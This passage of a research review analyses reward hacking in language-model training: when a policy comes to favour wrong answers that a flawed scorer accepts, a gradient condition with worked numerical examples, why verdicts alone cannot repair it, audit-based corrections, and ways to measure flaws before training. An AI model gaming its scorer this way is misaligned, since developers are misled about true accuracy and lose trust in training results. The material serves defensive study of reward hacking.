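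Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, hacking began 97% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, and the policy legitimately solved slightly more problems before then. Reordering only delayed the hacking, because the loophole stayed open throughout.

### When a hack gains on a correct answer

A wrong answer that the scorer accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so it isn't obvious why training should favour either. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which training favours the accepted wrong answers. They assume that the scorer never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of average reward in tiny steps.

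Divide all answers into correct ones (G), hacks, meaning wrong answers that the scorer accepts (H), and rejected ones (N). Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

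The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖ ‖² is a squared length. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It increases with q because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share.

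For a numerical example, based on their simulation, take a policy with two adjustable weights, one for each feature of an answer:

| Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Hack | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected | 0 | −0.5 |

At the start of training, the difference between two groups' gradients is just the difference between their features. So s_H − s_G = (0, 2) and s_G − s_N = (1, −0.5). Leakage is 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and hack bias is 4q. The hacked share therefore grows if q is above 0.25. With two thirds of answers accepted at the start, the outcomes are:

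| Hacks among accepted answers | Leakage plus hack bias | Hacked share at first | Correct answers in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Shrinks | Rise |
| 30% | 0.2 | Grows | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | 1.0 | Grows | Fall |

In the middle row, correct answers become more common at first even though hacks are gaining on them, because the policy is also producing fewer rejected answers. If p is the share of answers accepted, correctness falls only once

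p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

At the start, the two sides are 0.006 and 0.035 in the 30% case, and 0.037 and 0.031 in the 50% case. A developer in the 30% case could check true accuracy early, see it improving, and not foresee that the flaw would later be exploited.

Rejected answers matter too, although they receive no reward. Changing their second feature from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers leakage to −3, and correctness no longer declined in the simulation. Changing it to −1.5 raises leakage to 1, and correctness began to decline almost at once.

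The condition also helps explain why training tolerates random errors. If a scorer accepts wrong answers regardless of their content, the accepted ones resemble the rejected ones, so s_H is about equal to s_N. The left side then becomes −(1 − q)‖s_G − s_N‖², which is negative, and the hacked share shrinks.

These gradients change as the policy changes, so the condition describes one moment of training. It would be hard to calculate for a large model without knowing which answers are hacks.

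### What the scorer's verdicts cannot repair

Moya and colleagues prove that a training record may not reveal errors, and their argument also applies to repairing them. Suppose a developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong but not which ones. The training record would be identical in a second world where every hack is correct and every correct answer is a hack, so any correction based on it would have the same effect on the policy in both worlds. A correction that makes hacks rarer in the first world would make correct answers rarer in the second. No method that relies on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct answers rarer.

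This applies to the common penalty for drifting from the original model, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The result rules out only a guarantee, so a method may still work on a particular task.

Audits of accepted answers supply the missing information, as in the paper's experiment with digit sequences. The paper's projected audit correction uses the audits to estimate the direction that makes hacks more likely, and pushes the policy the other way. It first removes any part of that push that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any probability taken from hacks must go to correct answers. In the 30% example, the correction acts almost entirely on feature 2, the only one that distinguishes hacks from correct answers. Ordinary training raises the probability of a hack at a rate of 0.021, and the correction lowers it at a rate of 0.078 times its strength,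 so hacks become rarer once the strength exceeds about 0.27.

In the digit experiment, auditing a random quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the audits. With full auditing, a simpler correction that skipped the removal step ended at 98.4% correct, compared with 97.2% for the projected version, which included it. The projected version improved faster, reaching 85% after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 66% for the simpler one. Hacking remained common in simulations that audited the same small set of answers throughout instead of selecting answers at random.

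### Properties to test before training

These studies suggest three measurements that a developer could make on a known flaw:

| Property | Measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy stumbles on the flaw | Sample the starting policy and count | Causal: researchers set the frequency by seeding |
| How hard honest success is | Share of the starting policy's answers that are correct | Partly causal: researchers switched the problems, but the sets differed in source as well as difficulty |
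| How systematic the error is | Share of problems on which the scorer accepts the same pattern | Mostly correlational: researchers compared existing flaws, and removed one in only four runs |

For frequency, all three seeded runs that had an unseeded counterpart led to exploitation, and none of the counterparts did. The effect of the dose is less certain. Policies exploited none of 112 patterns at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest, a trend that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Deng and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per problem while keeping the starting policy fixed, and their results support the same conclusion.

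The comparisons of systematic error used whatever false-positive rates the judges already had, so a pattern that a judge often wrongly accepts may also differ from the others in other ways. Moya and colleagues' condition provides a mechanism, and the experiments that deliberately planted random and systematic errors provide the causal evidence that these comparisons lack.

A flaw's frequency is hardest to measure when the flaw is rare. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that a hack's initial frequency can help predict whether it will emerge, but that no level of rarity is safe. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to look for hacks that ordinary sampling would miss. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, let the copy write the start of the reasoning, and have the original model continue it. They then correct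 for how unlikely the original was to start that way. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.
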